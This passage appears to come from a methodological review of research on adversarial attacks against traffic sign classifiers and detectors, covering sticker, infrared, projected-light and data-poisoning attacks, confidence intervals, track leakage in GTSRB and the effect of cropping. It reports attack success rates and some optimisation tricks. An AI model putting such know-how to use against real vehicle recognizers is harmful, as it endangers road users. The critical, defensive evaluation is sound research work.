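This is better evidence than the original experiment that the method works for many combinations of signs. It is weaker evidence that the method works at different distances and angles, because Zhao and Stamm photographed each design only once, from straight ahead. Both studies tested the same trained network.

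The six signs still limit what one can learn about defenses. Some of the defenses that Zhao and Stamm tried made LISA-CNN less accurate on clean signs, and several of the reported drops in accuracy are exactly 16.67% or 33.33%. A defense would cause such a drop if it made LISA-CNN misclassify one or two more of the six signs.

### The same setup in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were still using LISA-CNN eight years after its introduction. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for a spot where the same plain black or white rectangle would fool the classifier on any sign. They tested only LISA-CNN because, they wrote, it is the "most common model used for traffic sign recognition". Their paper offers no evidence that any car uses LISA-CNN, though it may be the most common model in attack studies.

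One study tested three images from Google Street View: a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign. LISA-CNN, trained on 16 sign types, recognized all three without stickers. A program then tried rectangles of many sizes in every position and kept the spot that worked best on average. For four of the six combinations of black and white stickers, it found a spot where LISA-CNN misread all three signs, usually as a pedestrian crossing. For the other two, which used only white stickers, the classifier still read the yield sign correctly.

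An advantage of Street View is that none of the pictures come from the training data. But Etim and Szefer searched for the best sticker position on the same three pictures they used to report the result, so we don't know whether that position would work on another sign. The most effective single black sticker was also large, at 40% by 50% of the sign, so some of the errors may simply come from covering up the sign.

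Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*. They shone an infrared flashlight at a sign through a printed transparent film, creating a pattern that people can't see but a camera without an infrared filter can. They simulated this on both datasets, using LISA-CNN for the American signs and another simple network for the German ones. The two classifiers got 99.63% and 98.76% right on clean test sets that the researchers call "normalized". Elsewhere in the paper, they use that term for adjusting each picture to the dataset's average brightness, because many of the originals are too dark or too bright. If they did that here, the clean test was easier than the original one.

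The researchers took 150 images each of the stop sign and eight speed limits from GTSRB. GTSRB has 30 images per physical sign, so 150 images may show as few as five physical signs. They took every image of the stop sign and four speed limits from LISA. In dim light, the attack turned German speed limits into the highest speed limit in 99.9% of cases and German stop signs into a speed limit in 76.4%. For the American signs, the figures were 100% and 98.5%. The researchers suspect that LISA-CNN is easier to fool because it distinguishes fewer types of sign. If so, some of the success on LISA comes from the shortened list of signs.

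These results are for per-instance attacks, which often made a hundred or more queries to the classifier for each image. For the physical tests, the researchers printed ten patterns for each of several scenarios. All of them worked indoors, and eight to ten per scenario worked in a parking lot. When the researchers drove past the sign at 30 km/h, the classifier misclassified 84% to 98% of the cropped frames, depending on the scenario.

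Zimmer and colleagues also ran the simulated attack on three much larger, more modern networks trained on GTSRB. It fooled each of them on more than 97% of the images, compared with 95% for the simple classifier. So at least for this attack, the high success rates are not due to old and weak classifiers.

The 2025 study *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* keeps all 47 LISA sign types, which is unusual. Its classifier takes images of 128 by 128 pixels and gets 84.93% of the clean ones right, the lowest clean accuracy of any study here. The attack adds faint noise to the whole image, including the background. With the same limit on the noise, accuracy fell to 17.3% when the noise was computed in one step and to 5.2% when it was computed in ten. Always answering "stop" would be more accurate than that on LISA. These results aren't comparable with those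 for stickers, which leave the background unchanged.

*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for "GTSRB-CNN", but despite the name, the researchers reused only the network's design and trained it on TSRD, a collection of Chinese signs. Their patch is a narrow ring along the edge of the sign, where drivers are less likely to notice it. The attack set has 265 images, five for each of 53 sign types, and some came from the training data. The researchers included only images that all four of their classifiers recognized, so GTSRB-CNN's clean accuracy on this set was 100%, compared with 98.39% on the ordinary test set. The attack fooled it on up to 84.1% of the 265 images. When the researchers printed attacked signs on A4 paper and photographed them from at most 1.5 meters away, the rate was 78.3%.

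*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) used GTSRB and what it calls "the common 16-class subset" of LISA. It computed all the attacked pictures against two older classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, and then tested four newer networks on them. On GTSRB, the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, from 96.0% to 50.4%, and that of Swin-T, a more recent design, from 99.5% to 66.9%. The paper's new training method recovered 4.4 and 2.2 points of these losses, respectively. The comparison between defenses is fair because they all faced the same pictures. But the paper did not compute stickers against the defended networks themselves, as a white-box attacker would, so the losses could well be larger.

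The table lists the studies up to 2025.

| Study | Sign types | Images attacked | Clean accuracy | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, LISA-CNN | 17 of 47 | 15 photos of a stop sign, plus video frames | 91% | 100% of photos, 84.8% of frames (targeted) |
| Eykholt and colleagues, GTSRB-CNN | 43, with American stop signs | 15 photos of a stop sign, plus video frames | 95.7% | 80% of photos, 87.5% of frames (targeted) |
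| Wu and colleagues | 16 from LISA | 40 stop signs, simulated stickers | 98.69%; 100% on the 40 | Over 50% misread after adversarial training, under 10% with the new defense |
| Zhao and Stamm | 16 or 17 from LISA | 90 photos of 6 signs | 100% on 66 photos | 95.6% targeted, 100% untargeted |
| Etim and Szefer | 16 from LISA | 3 Street View images | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 misread in four sticker settings, 2 of 3 in two |
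| Zimmer and colleagues, GTSRB | 43, of which 9 attacked | 150 per attacked type, simulated | 98.76% | 76.4% to 99.9% in dim light (targeted) |
| Zimmer and colleagues, LISA | 5 attacked | All images of these types, simulated | 99.63% | 98.5% to 100% in dim light (targeted) |
| *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* | All 47 from LISA | Test images, noise on the whole picture | 84.93% | Accuracy falls to 17.3% or 5.2% |
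| Ji and colleagues | 53 of 58 from TSRD (China) | 265 images, all recognized when clean | 98.39%; 100% on the 265 | 84.1% simulated, 78.3% printed |

### Why do researchers keep using these datasets?

Attack studies use GTSRB and LISA partly because the pictures and the networks that classify them are small, so experiments need little computing power. The classifier in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) has 0.73 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, and works on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A student can train such a network and attack it thousands of times without a large computer. Testing on stored pictures also avoids changing real road signs, which Etim and Szefer point out can be illegal and dangerous.

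Shared images also let researchers compare methods, because differences in the results can't come from the images. The 2026 study of certified defenses tests every method on the same 2,000 GTSRB test images, with the patch in the same places. The network without a defense classifies 97.9% of these images correctly when they are clean and 76.1% when they have a patch of 5 by 5 pixels.

The advantage is mostly lost when results from different papers are compared. No two studies in the table attack the same images in the same way, even when they use the same network design. The clean accuracy reported for LISA-CNN ranges from 91% to 100%, depending on the sign types and images used. GTSRB has a fixed test set, but the certified-defense study trained on 26,640 images, while the full training set has more than 39,000. To show that a new defense beats an old one, researchers therefore have to rerun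 the old one on their own images, as MohajerAnsari and colleagues did with nine earlier defenses.

Perhaps the best argument for cropped signs is that they isolate the classifier in a two-stage recognizer. An attack on the whole system can fail because the detector missed the sign, the classifier read the sign correctly despite the patch, or the car's software ignored the result. Testing the classifier alone helps tell these causes apart.

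Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, similarly defend testing only the models. They argue that planning and control software differs so much between cars that a result for one car would reveal little about another, while all cars need to recognize signs. Their attack uses infrared lights on a spinning fan in front of the sign. At each distance, they filmed for 30 seconds and measured the share of misread frames. With the fan showing a full circle on a 30 km/h sign, a ResNet-50 classifier misread 3% of the frames from 5 meters, 77% from 10 meters, 100% from 15 meters and 56% from 20 meters. With the lights off, it read the sign correctly at every distance, so the fan itself did not cause the errors.

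An experiment like this can show exactly when a classifier fails, which is much harder to learn from the behavior of a whole car. But it assumes that the detector has found the sign and cut it out much as the researchers did. Zimmer and colleagues also attacked detectors in full street scenes. One detector was a YOLO model trained on Mapillary photographs, and the attack hid an average of 98.3% of the signs from it. However, they used only 225 images of speed limit and stop signs, and only signs larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

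## How do small samples, repeated images and uneven classes change an attack result?

An attack that works on 3 out of 3 signs has the same 100% success rate as one that works on 40 out of 40, but the second result is much better evidence. A confidence interval shows the size of this difference.

### How low could the true rate be?

Suppose an attack works on a share *p* of all stop signs, and a researcher tries it on *n* of them, picked at random. The chance that it works every time is *p* to the power of *n*. If *p* is 50% and *n* is 3, that chance is one in eight, so a perfect score on three signs hardly rules out an attack that fails half the time. The usual 95% interval excludes a value of *p* only if a perfect score would then have had a chance of less than 2.5%. (The other 2.5% is for errors in the opposite direction.) The lower end is the value at which the chance is exactly 2.5%:

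lower end = 0.025^(1/n)

If an attack succeeds in all 40 trials, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 91%. For 3 successes in 3 trials, it is about 29%. Raising it to 99% would take almost 370 successes without a failure.

In their best result, Etim and Szefer's stickers fooled LISA-CNN on all three of their Street View images. With only three images, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 29%. Even that lower bound is too high, because they chose the sticker's position on the same three images.

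Without an attack, the undefended classifier of Wu and colleagues recognized all 40 stop signs, but with so few signs its true accuracy could be as low as 91%. After the longest version of their simulated sticker attack, with 1,000 steps of computation, it still recognized 10 of the 40. The attack success rate was therefore 75%, with an interval from about 59% to 87%. Eykholt and colleagues had fooled the same network design in all 15 photographs, which would give an interval from 78% to 100% if the photographs were independent trials. The two intervals overlap, so chance could explain a good part of the difference between 75% and 100%.

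But the 15 photographs aren't separate trials. They all show the same stickers on the same stop sign, so the result of one helps to predict the next. If the stickers work from 20 feet away, they will probably also work from 19. As evidence about other stop signs, the photographs are worth little more than one trial, and the confidence interval for one success in one trial has a lower end of 2.5%.

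Wu's 40 images may also include several of the same sign. They come from LISA, which consists of video frames, and the paper doesn't say how many different signs they show. If there were ten signs with four images each, and images of the same sign always gave the same result, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score would drop from 91% to 69%.

### What are 12,630 images of 421 signs worth?

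The GTSRB test set has 12,630 images, but they show only about 421 physical signs, with 30 images of each. The more similar an attack's results are within a track (the set of images of one sign), the less information the repeated images add.

Score each image 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let σ² be the variance of these scores. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two images of the same sign. If ρ is 0, two images of one sign are no more alike in their results than images of two different signs. If ρ is 1, the attack works on either all the images of a sign or none. The sum of the scores over a track of *m* images then has the variance

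mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second term on the left comes from the pairs of images within the track, and separate trials would not have it. Repeated views therefore multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, and *n* images are worth only as much as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate ones. For an attack that succeeds on 90% of the GTSRB test images, the error bar is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n_eff), which gives these values:

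| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% error bar on a 90% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,630 | ±0.5 points |
| 0.1 | about 3,240 | ±1.0 points |
| 0.5 | about 815 | ±2.1 points |
| 1 | 421 | ±2.9 points |

Even a small ρ matters because the formula multiplies it by 29. If two attacks score 90% and 91%, the difference looks solid with an error bar of half a point, but not with one of two or three points. (Researchers who try both attacks on the same images can compare them sign by sign, which is more precise. They still have to count signs.)

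The errors of the committee that won the 2011 contest give an idea of ρ for clean images. The committee made about 68 errors on 421 signs, or one for every six signs. Stallkamp and colleagues found that a single overexposed sign caused over 15% of these errors, or at least 11, whereas if the errors had been independent, no sign would have had more than a few. Even if no other sign had more than one error, this sign would put ρ at about 0.05 and cut the effective sample size to about 5,100.

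Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence of dependence in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, which studied whether a car could recognize signs better by combining several images. They added simulated rain, haze, dirt and other defects to GTSRB tracks and took ten consecutive images from each. Their classifier misread 7.89% of single images, and a vote among all ten images was still wrong for 3.69% of the signs. If errors occurred independently at the single-image rate, at least five of the ten images would be wrong for only about one sign in 2,000, so voting should have removed nearly all the errors. Groß and colleagues explain that conditions change slowly or not at all during an approach, so the classifier repeats its mistakes. Their simulation probably strengthened this effect, because most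 of the defects stayed the same for the whole track.

Neither example measures ρ for an attack, and ρ probably differs between attacks. A per-instance patch, computed separately for each image, may give more varied results within a track than one fixed sticker that either works on a sign or doesn't.

A reliable error bar is easy to calculate when the data has track numbers. The researcher draws whole tracks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test, calculates the success rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the success rates is the error bar. GTSRB has track numbers for its training images but not for its shuffled test images. According to a guide from the university BYU-Idaho, the first five digits of each training image's file name are the track number. Groß and colleagues therefore ignored the official test set and divided the training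 tracks, using 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing.

### What if the same sign is in the training data?

Repeated images can also distort the success rate if some images of a sign are in the training data and others are in the test data. This leakage can let a classifier do well by memorizing the scratches, shadows and backgrounds of particular signs, so its score is a less reliable measure of how it performs on new signs.

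If a researcher splits the GTSRB training images at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, then on average 23 of the 29 other images from a test image's track land in the training set. The chance that none do is practically zero. Matching the proportions of sign types doesn't change this. The only remedy is to keep all images from a track on the same side of the split, as the official GTSRB split does.

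Leakage affects attack and defense results as well as clean accuracy. A defense may appear to work because the network has learned to recognize the particular signs in the test set under a patch. If a researcher computes a per-class patch on some images of a sign and tests it on other images of the same sign, the patch will seem to work better on new signs than it does.

The problem is older than GTSRB. Stallkamp and colleagues complained in 2012 that they could not tell whether two earlier studies, one on American speed limits and one on about 36,000 images of Spanish signs, had kept images of the same sign in the same set. Some researchers have since undone the separation in GTSRB. *Evaluating the Reliability of CNN Models on Classifying Traffic and Road Signs* (2023) merged the official training and test sets and redivided all the images 70:10:20, matching only the sign types. After such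 a merger, file names cannot be used to keep all the tracks together, because a quarter of the images have no track number.

### Did the 2025 poisoning study split by track?

*Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong, 2025) studies attacks on the training data. The attacker adds faint noise to the training images, using the same pattern for every image of a sign type. The network learns to recognize the noise, which is easier than learning the sign, and fails on images without it. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.90% to 10.6% with the strongest noise and to 52.1% with the weakest.

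The researchers used 31,367 images for training and 7,842 for testing, which add up to the 39,209 images of the official training set. They don't say how they divided the images, but they must have split at least one track, which puts the same sign in both sets. Every track has 30 images except one, which has 29, so any set of complete tracks must contain a multiple of 30 images, or one fewer. But 31,367 is 17 more than a multiple of 30, and 7,842 is 12 more.

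We can't tell from the arithmetic whether it is one sign or all 1,307. The training set is 80% of the images, rounded down to a whole number. The split was probably random, since an ordinary random split would produce that number.

Hapuarachchi and colleagues' 99.90% accuracy does not prove leakage either, although it means only about eight errors. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which introduces a set of computer-generated signs, reports 99.9% for a network trained and tested on the official GTSRB split, where no physical sign appears in both the training and test images. A student's post on HackerNoon, a technology website, gives some evidence of leakage. The student set aside 3,870 images, apparently three whole tracks for each of the 43 sign types, and a ResNet-18 network classified 98.1% of them correctly, or 98.7% after training on randomly altered images. Hapuarachchi and colleagues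 used the same network design, but the training differed and the student's test gave rare sign types as much weight as common ones, so the gap of one or two points may have nothing to do with leakage.

Leakage could hardly explain the main result, because it can't turn a drop of 89 points into a small one. Some other findings are less certain. With medium noise, the researchers' defense restored accuracy to 99.59%, against 98.87% for adversarial training. The difference is about 56 images, fewer than two tracks contain. The defense also adds altered training images until accuracy reaches a target on what appears to be the same set of 7,842 images used for this comparison, which could favor it slightly.

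Leakage would matter most for the study's seemingly reassuring conclusion that the attack works only if all the data are poisoned. The evidence is that accuracy recovered to over 90% when the attacker left just 5% of the training images clean. If both the split and the choice of clean images were random, the training set would have contained at least one clean image of about 70% of the physical signs in the test. A car on the road would meet signs with no clean images in the training set. The attack might work better there, and repeating the experiment after splitting the data by whole tracks would settle the question.

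### How much does leakage raise a score?

There seems to be no published comparison of random and track-wise splits on GTSRB or LISA. Toshniwal, Loya and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Detection and Classification on GTRSB*, mention an earlier network that scored 99.2% on its validation images and 96% on test images. Either leakage or a harder test set could produce that gap. Their own network, with the same 31,367 and 7,842 images as the poisoning study, shows no such gap, scoring 95.85% on the smaller set and 96% on the 12,630 official test images, although the paper is not entirely clear about which images the first figure refers to.

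Researchers have measured larger effects on other kinds of pictures. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) trained a small detector on GWHD, a collection of wheat field photographs. With a random split, the detector reached an mAP of 80.0 on the validation images but only 61.5 on a separate test set. Keeping related photographs together removed 98.5% of the near-duplicates and changed the two scores to 70.0 and 62.5. The better split mainly corrected an inflated validation score and hardly changed the detector's performance on the separate test.

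Consecutive frames of driving footage also differ very little, so a random split can give overly positive results, as Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2025) point out in *D-LeDe*. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), deliberately leaking images into a clean split, first 10% and then 20%, raised the detector's scores by more than 12% at each step. In a split that already had leakage, adding more never raised them by more than 5%. The study therefore proposes deliberate leakage as a test. If the scores barely rise, the split probably had leakage already. The test won't work for most GTSRB classifiers, because a score of 99% cannot rise by 12%.

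Some recent work avoids this problem in how it splits the data. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which uses cropped images of French railway signals, puts each sequence entirely into the training set or the test set. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a benchmark with about a million sign images from many sources, uses a stricter split that leaves out all training images from the source being tested, including altered copies. This also keeps images from the same camera out of both sets, which a track-wise split of GTSRB can't do because all its signs were filmed with one camera. The network in *Synset Signset Germany* that scored 99.9% on GTSRB scored only 77.1% on another sign dataset, CATERED.

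### Why do common signs attract errors?

Eight speed limits make up a third of GTSRB, and Stallkamp and colleagues blamed this for the linear method's habit of mistaking other round signs for speed limits. The method chooses the sign type with the highest probability given the picture, which is proportional to

(how typical the picture is of that type) × (how common the type is)

The 50 km/h limit has five times as many images as the sign that bans trucks. Suppose a blurred picture is three times as typical of the truck ban as of the 50 km/h limit. Once class frequency is taken into account, the odds are five to three in favor of the speed limit. Favoring the more common sign in this way is sensible for maximizing overall test accuracy, because the test set has the same mix of signs as the training set. However, it lowers accuracy on the truck ban, because most of the doubtful pictures are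 classified as the speed limit.

The random forest in the contest had a similar overall accuracy, but Stallkamp and colleagues found that the imbalance did not affect it. They thought this was because each tree learns from its own random sample of images, in which the class proportions can be quite different.

Factors other than rarity also make a sign hard to recognize. Both methods did worst on signs that end a restriction, where the linear method scored 85.8% and the random forest 87.5%. This group has 360 test images of only 12 signs, so misclassifying every image of one sign lowers the score by more than 8 percentage points.

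A sticker also makes a sign ambiguous, so a classifier under attack may tend to mistake signs for types that were common in its training data. This could explain why LISA-CNN took the sign for a pedestrian crossing in 15 of the 16 misreadings that Etim and Szefer's stickers caused. They write that they have no insight into the cause. Perhaps the training data contained many pedestrian crossings.

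Nobody appears to have tested whether class frequency causes the pedestrian crossing errors. One reason to doubt it is that stop signs make up 23% of LISA's annotations, yet LISA-CNN never misread a stickered yield or merge sign as a stop sign. The errors may instead occur because a dark rectangle in the middle of a sign looks a bit like the walking figure on a pedestrian crossing sign. The 16 misreadings come from only three pictures, so they are far from independent. A test would be to retrain LISA-CNN with equally many images of each type and repeat the search. If most of the errors were still pedestrian crossings, class frequency would not be the cause.

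*Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) balanced the GTSRB training set by giving every type 400 images, discarding some from the larger types and adding rotated, shifted or zoomed copies to the smaller ones. This stops the classifier from favoring common types, but the 400 images of each of the rarest types still show only seven different signs. The copies can also cause leakage if a researcher makes them before splitting the data.

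### One attack, two averages

Even if the classifier treats all types alike, uneven classes raise the question of how to average the results. Take a hypothetical test with many speed limits and few roundabout signs, all of which the classifier recognizes when they are clean:

| | Physical signs | Images | Images misread under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 30 | 900 | 90 | 10% |
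| Roundabout | 2 | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Average over images | 32 | 960 | 144 | 15% |
| Macro-average over types | | | | 50% |

The 15% is the chance that the attack works on an image drawn at random from this dataset. The 50% is the average over the two sign types. Both are correct, but the 10% and the 90% are the most useful figures for judging whether the attack is dangerous.

The macro-average is fairer to rare signs, but a single sign can change it more. If the attack had failed on every image of one of the two roundabout signs, the success rate for roundabouts would have been 45%. The macro-average would have dropped from 50% to 27.5%, while the average over images would have dropped only from 15% to about 12%.

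The results of Toshniwal and colleagues show the same gap without an attack. Their network got 96% of the official test images right, but the macro-average over the 43 sign types was 92%. The error rate is therefore 4% if each image counts equally and 8% if each type does. The network did worst on the pedestrian warning sign, with 48% right. The 60 test images of this type show only two physical signs, so the network may have recognized one of them in almost every image and the other in almost none.

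The contest organizers counted every image equally because they considered each sign equally important, however common its type. The REAP figures quoted earlier are instead macro-averages, which give each class equal weight. Ertler and colleagues matched the parts of MTSD so that the smaller ones would not have too few rare signs, but ten images of a type are still not a reliable sample.

### What happens when researchers drop the difficult signs?

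Most attack studies on LISA leave out the rare sign types, and Wu and colleagues chose their types partly to avoid blurry images as well. The 4,657 images they kept are 59% of LISA's annotations, so their clean accuracy of 98.69% does not cover the other 41%. On the road, a classifier trained on only 16 types would misclassify every sign of another type, unless another part of the system rejected it.

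The effect of leaving out blurred images on attack results is harder to predict. A classifier often gets a blurred sign right by only a small margin, so a weak attack may be enough to change the predicted class. Excluding these images probably lowers the attack success rate and makes both the classifier and any defense look stronger.

Fewer sign types also mean fewer possible wrong answers. Deleting a type from a trained classifier's list could only make untargeted attacks less successful. If "curve left" were deleted, a stop sign misread as "curve left" would get the next most probable answer, which might be "stop". But researchers train a new classifier on the shorter list, and it may learn less about the details that distinguish signs. Zimmer and colleagues suspected that this made LISA-CNN easier to fool. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to train the same network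 on both lists and attack the same images.

A targeted attack can only aim for a class that the classifier was trained on. LISA has only two images of the 55 mph speed limit sign, so a classifier trained on the common sign types has no class for it, and no sticker can produce that result. Attacks could turn stop signs into "speed limit 45" because LISA happened to contain enough images of that sign. A car's recognizer would have to recognize every speed limit used where the car is sold, and an attacker could choose the most dangerous of them.

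## What changes when the sign is cropped out of the street scene?

In 2017, two ordinary detectors looked at the stop signs that had fooled LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN and found them. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos that Eykholt and colleagues had published, without cropping them. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. (The paper gives no detection rates, because the researchers thought the effect too strong to need a statistical test.)

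Lu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to cropping, which changes the task in at least five ways, only some of which help the attacker.

### The sign is already found

An attack on a cropped sign doesn't have to work against a detector, and the sign is always in roughly the same place in the image. In a full street scene, the sign can appear anywhere. YOLO v2, for example, divides the picture into 19 by 19 cells and computes five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to keep the probability of "stop sign" below the threshold in every box. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted their sticker method to this detector. Their first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they placed and rotated the sign at random while computing the pattern.

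Tests on cropped signs can't measure whether an attack hides a sign from a detector, because cropping skips the detection step. If a sticker would make a detector miss the sign but the classifier still reads the crop correctly, the test counts the attack as a failure.

### The classifier has to give an answer

A classifier has to assign one of its sign types (43 for GTSRB, 16 or 17 for LISA-CNN) to any picture. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) exploited this in *DARTS* to make a classifier label company logos as traffic signs of their choice. Their GTSRB classifier gave the unaltered logos different labels depending on the angle and brightness, mostly with low confidence. The researchers then computed small changes to seven logos, with 20 target sign types for each. The classifier assigned the target label to 120 of the 140 altered logos. When the researchers randomly varied the brightness,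 perspective and size, the success rate was 65%.

Discarding low-confidence answers, as Sitawarin and colleagues did, only partly makes up for the missing "not a sign" answer, because their classifier gave plain colored discs arbitrary labels with high confidence.

Such a threshold would hinder an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, but help one who only wants the sign to go unrecognized. Eykholt and colleagues list LISA-CNN's probabilities for their 15 photographs of a stop sign with "love" and "hate" stickers. The most probable answer was "speed limit 45" in ten photographs, "stop" in four and "yield" in one. If the system discarded every answer below 50%, only eight of the "speed limit 45" answers would remain, and none of the "stop" answers, because the highest of those was 40%. The targeted success rate would fall from 67% to 53%, but the share of photographs in which the system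 missed the stop sign would rise from 73% to 100%.

### Every sign comes out the same size

Scaling all crops to the same size removes most of the effect of distance, which helps the attacker. Take a 10-inch patch on a 36-inch stop sign. It spans 10/36, or about 28%, of the sign's width. In a tightly cropped picture of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 9 pixels, however far away the sign was. In the street scene, the patch shrinks along with the sign:

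| Width of the sign in the street scene | Width of the patch in the street scene | Width of the patch in a 32×32 crop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 28 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 40 pixels | 11 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 15 pixels | 4 pixels | 9 pixels |

Enlarging a small sign doesn't bring back lost detail. If a real patch is 4 pixels wide in the camera picture and enlarging the crop stretches it to 9, those 9 pixels are a blurred version of the original 4. But many simulated attacks add the pattern after scaling, which puts a sharp patch on a blurred sign. No camera would record that, and it makes the attack look stronger on distant signs than it would be in practice.

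Distance can weaken an attack considerably. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed attacked pictures of stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances for *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. With one of the attacks, YOLO detected 29% of the attacked signs and 65% of the clean ones from half a meter away. From 1.5 meters, it detected 27% of the attacked signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had practically no effect. At that distance, the camera could no longer resolve the attack's fine-grained pattern.

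One coarser pattern, which the researchers had computed for a classifier instead of YOLO, worked better from farther away. YOLO detected 47% of the signs with this pattern from half a meter (67% without it), but only 7% from 1.5 meters (30% without it). That set had only 30 pictures, so the 7% is two signs. Still, the result suggests that distance doesn't weaken every pattern.

### Fine patterns disappear

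Shrinking a large sign makes the attack harder because fewer pixels can carry the pattern. On a sign 100 pixels wide, the 10-inch patch covers about 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all. After scaling to 32 by 32, it covers only about 81. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that a printed pattern may also lose some of its effect when software crops it out of a video frame and scales it down, so they required their changes to have a minimum strength.

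A pattern may not need much detail. Zimmer and colleagues built their infrared patterns from small squares and tried three square sizes on GTSRB crops. When they tried to get speed limit signs misread as the lowest limit, the average success rate was 83% with single-pixel squares, 88% with 2-by-2-pixel squares and 76% with 4-by-4-pixel squares.

Lu and colleagues suspect that small pictures help the attacker, because fewer pixels need to change to confuse the classifier. By comparison, each prediction of the YOLO version they tested draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels. Their suspicion is plausible, but they didn't test it. One could do so by training one classifier design at several picture sizes and showing each version the same printed patch.

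### The attack can change the background

Most crops include a margin around the sign. A program that edits the image file can change the pixels in that margin, but an attacker who puts a sticker on the sign can't.

The smallest signs in GTSRB are 15 pixels wide and have a margin of 5 pixels on each side. The picture therefore measures 25 by 25 pixels, and the 15 by 15 box around the sign covers 36% of it. If an attack may alter every pixel, 64% of the pixels it can alter are outside the box, on sky, trees and walls. A round sign doesn't fill the corners of its box, so it covers only about 28% of the picture. Scaling the picture to 32 by 32 pixels doesn't change these shares. The problem is smaller for large signs, since the box around a sign 100 pixels wide with margins of 10 pixels covers 69% of the picture.

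Unless it is restricted to the sign, an attack on a small GTSRB image largely alters the background. The usual remedy is a mask that limits the changes to the sign's pixels. Eykholt et al. and Sitawarin et al. both used one. A mask is even more necessary in full scenes, because a sign often covers less than 1% of a street photograph.

Cropping also removes background that could have helped the recognizer. Lu and colleagues tested YOLO on 100 photographs of stop signs taken from a car, many from far away. It detected 30% of the signs in the full photographs but only 11% after they cropped closely around each sign. YOLO was trained on full scenes, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. But a detector can use clues that a sticker doesn't cover, such as the post. In *SLAP* (2020), a study of attacks with a light projector, one detector sometimes recognized a stop sign from its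 octagonal outline alone.

### The same attack on crops and on full scenes

The 2017 test by Lu and colleagues used the same stickers with and without cropping, but it does not isolate the effect of cropping. Eykholt and colleagues had computed those stickers for two small sign classifiers, while YOLO and Faster R-CNN were different networks with different training data. Stickers often fail on a network they were not made for, whether or not the sign is cropped.

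*SLAP* shows how large this second effect can be. The researchers projected patterns of light onto a real stop sign and filmed it from many distances and angles. They gave full video frames to two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN (a relative of Faster R-CNN). For the classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, they marked the sign by hand in the first frame, followed it with a tracking program, and scaled the crops to 32 by 32 pixels. They computed a separate pattern for each network and tested it on the others. In a dim room, the patterns for the classifiers hid the sign from the detectors in only 28% to 41% of frames. The patterns for the detectors fooled LISA-CNN in 16% to 22% of frames and never fooled GTSRB-CNN.

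So the detectors resisted attacks in 2017 at least partly because the attacks did not transfer to them. Attacks designed for detectors did better. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) fooled Faster R-CNN with a pattern that also worked on YOLO. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the detector found the sign but labeled it as something else, such as a vase, and that this required large, visible changes to the sign. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another attack on Faster R-CNN, also used patterns that a person would probably notice.

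In a 2018 study, Eykholt and colleagues put two rectangular stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from 30 feet away until it left the picture. They had computed the stickers to fool YOLO v2, which missed the sign in 210 of 247 frames indoors (85.0%) and 146 of 230 outdoors (63.5%). With the same stickers, Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 58.9% of frames indoors and 18.9% outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign worked better than the stickers outdoors, where YOLO v2 missed the sign in 72.5% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 40.2%. The stickers failed most often when part of the sign had left the picture.

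These rates are lower than the 100% in the lab and 84.8% on the road that the same group had reported for LISA-CNN, even though any failure to report a stop sign counted as a success here. The drop is consistent with full scenes being harder to attack, but it doesn't prove this, because the stickers, the sign's surroundings and the networks all differed, and the 2018 results don't include a rate for clean signs.

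Two later studies computed their attacks separately for classifiers and detectors, which makes the comparison fairer. The table shows the share of frames or pictures in which the recognizer failed. For the infrared attack by Zimmer and colleagues, the recognizer failed if it assigned any wrong sign type to a crop or missed the sign in a full scene.

| Test | Crops | Full scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Projected light, dim room | LISA-CNN 100%, GTSRB-CNN 99.9% | YOLOv3 100%, Mask R-CNN 97.1% |
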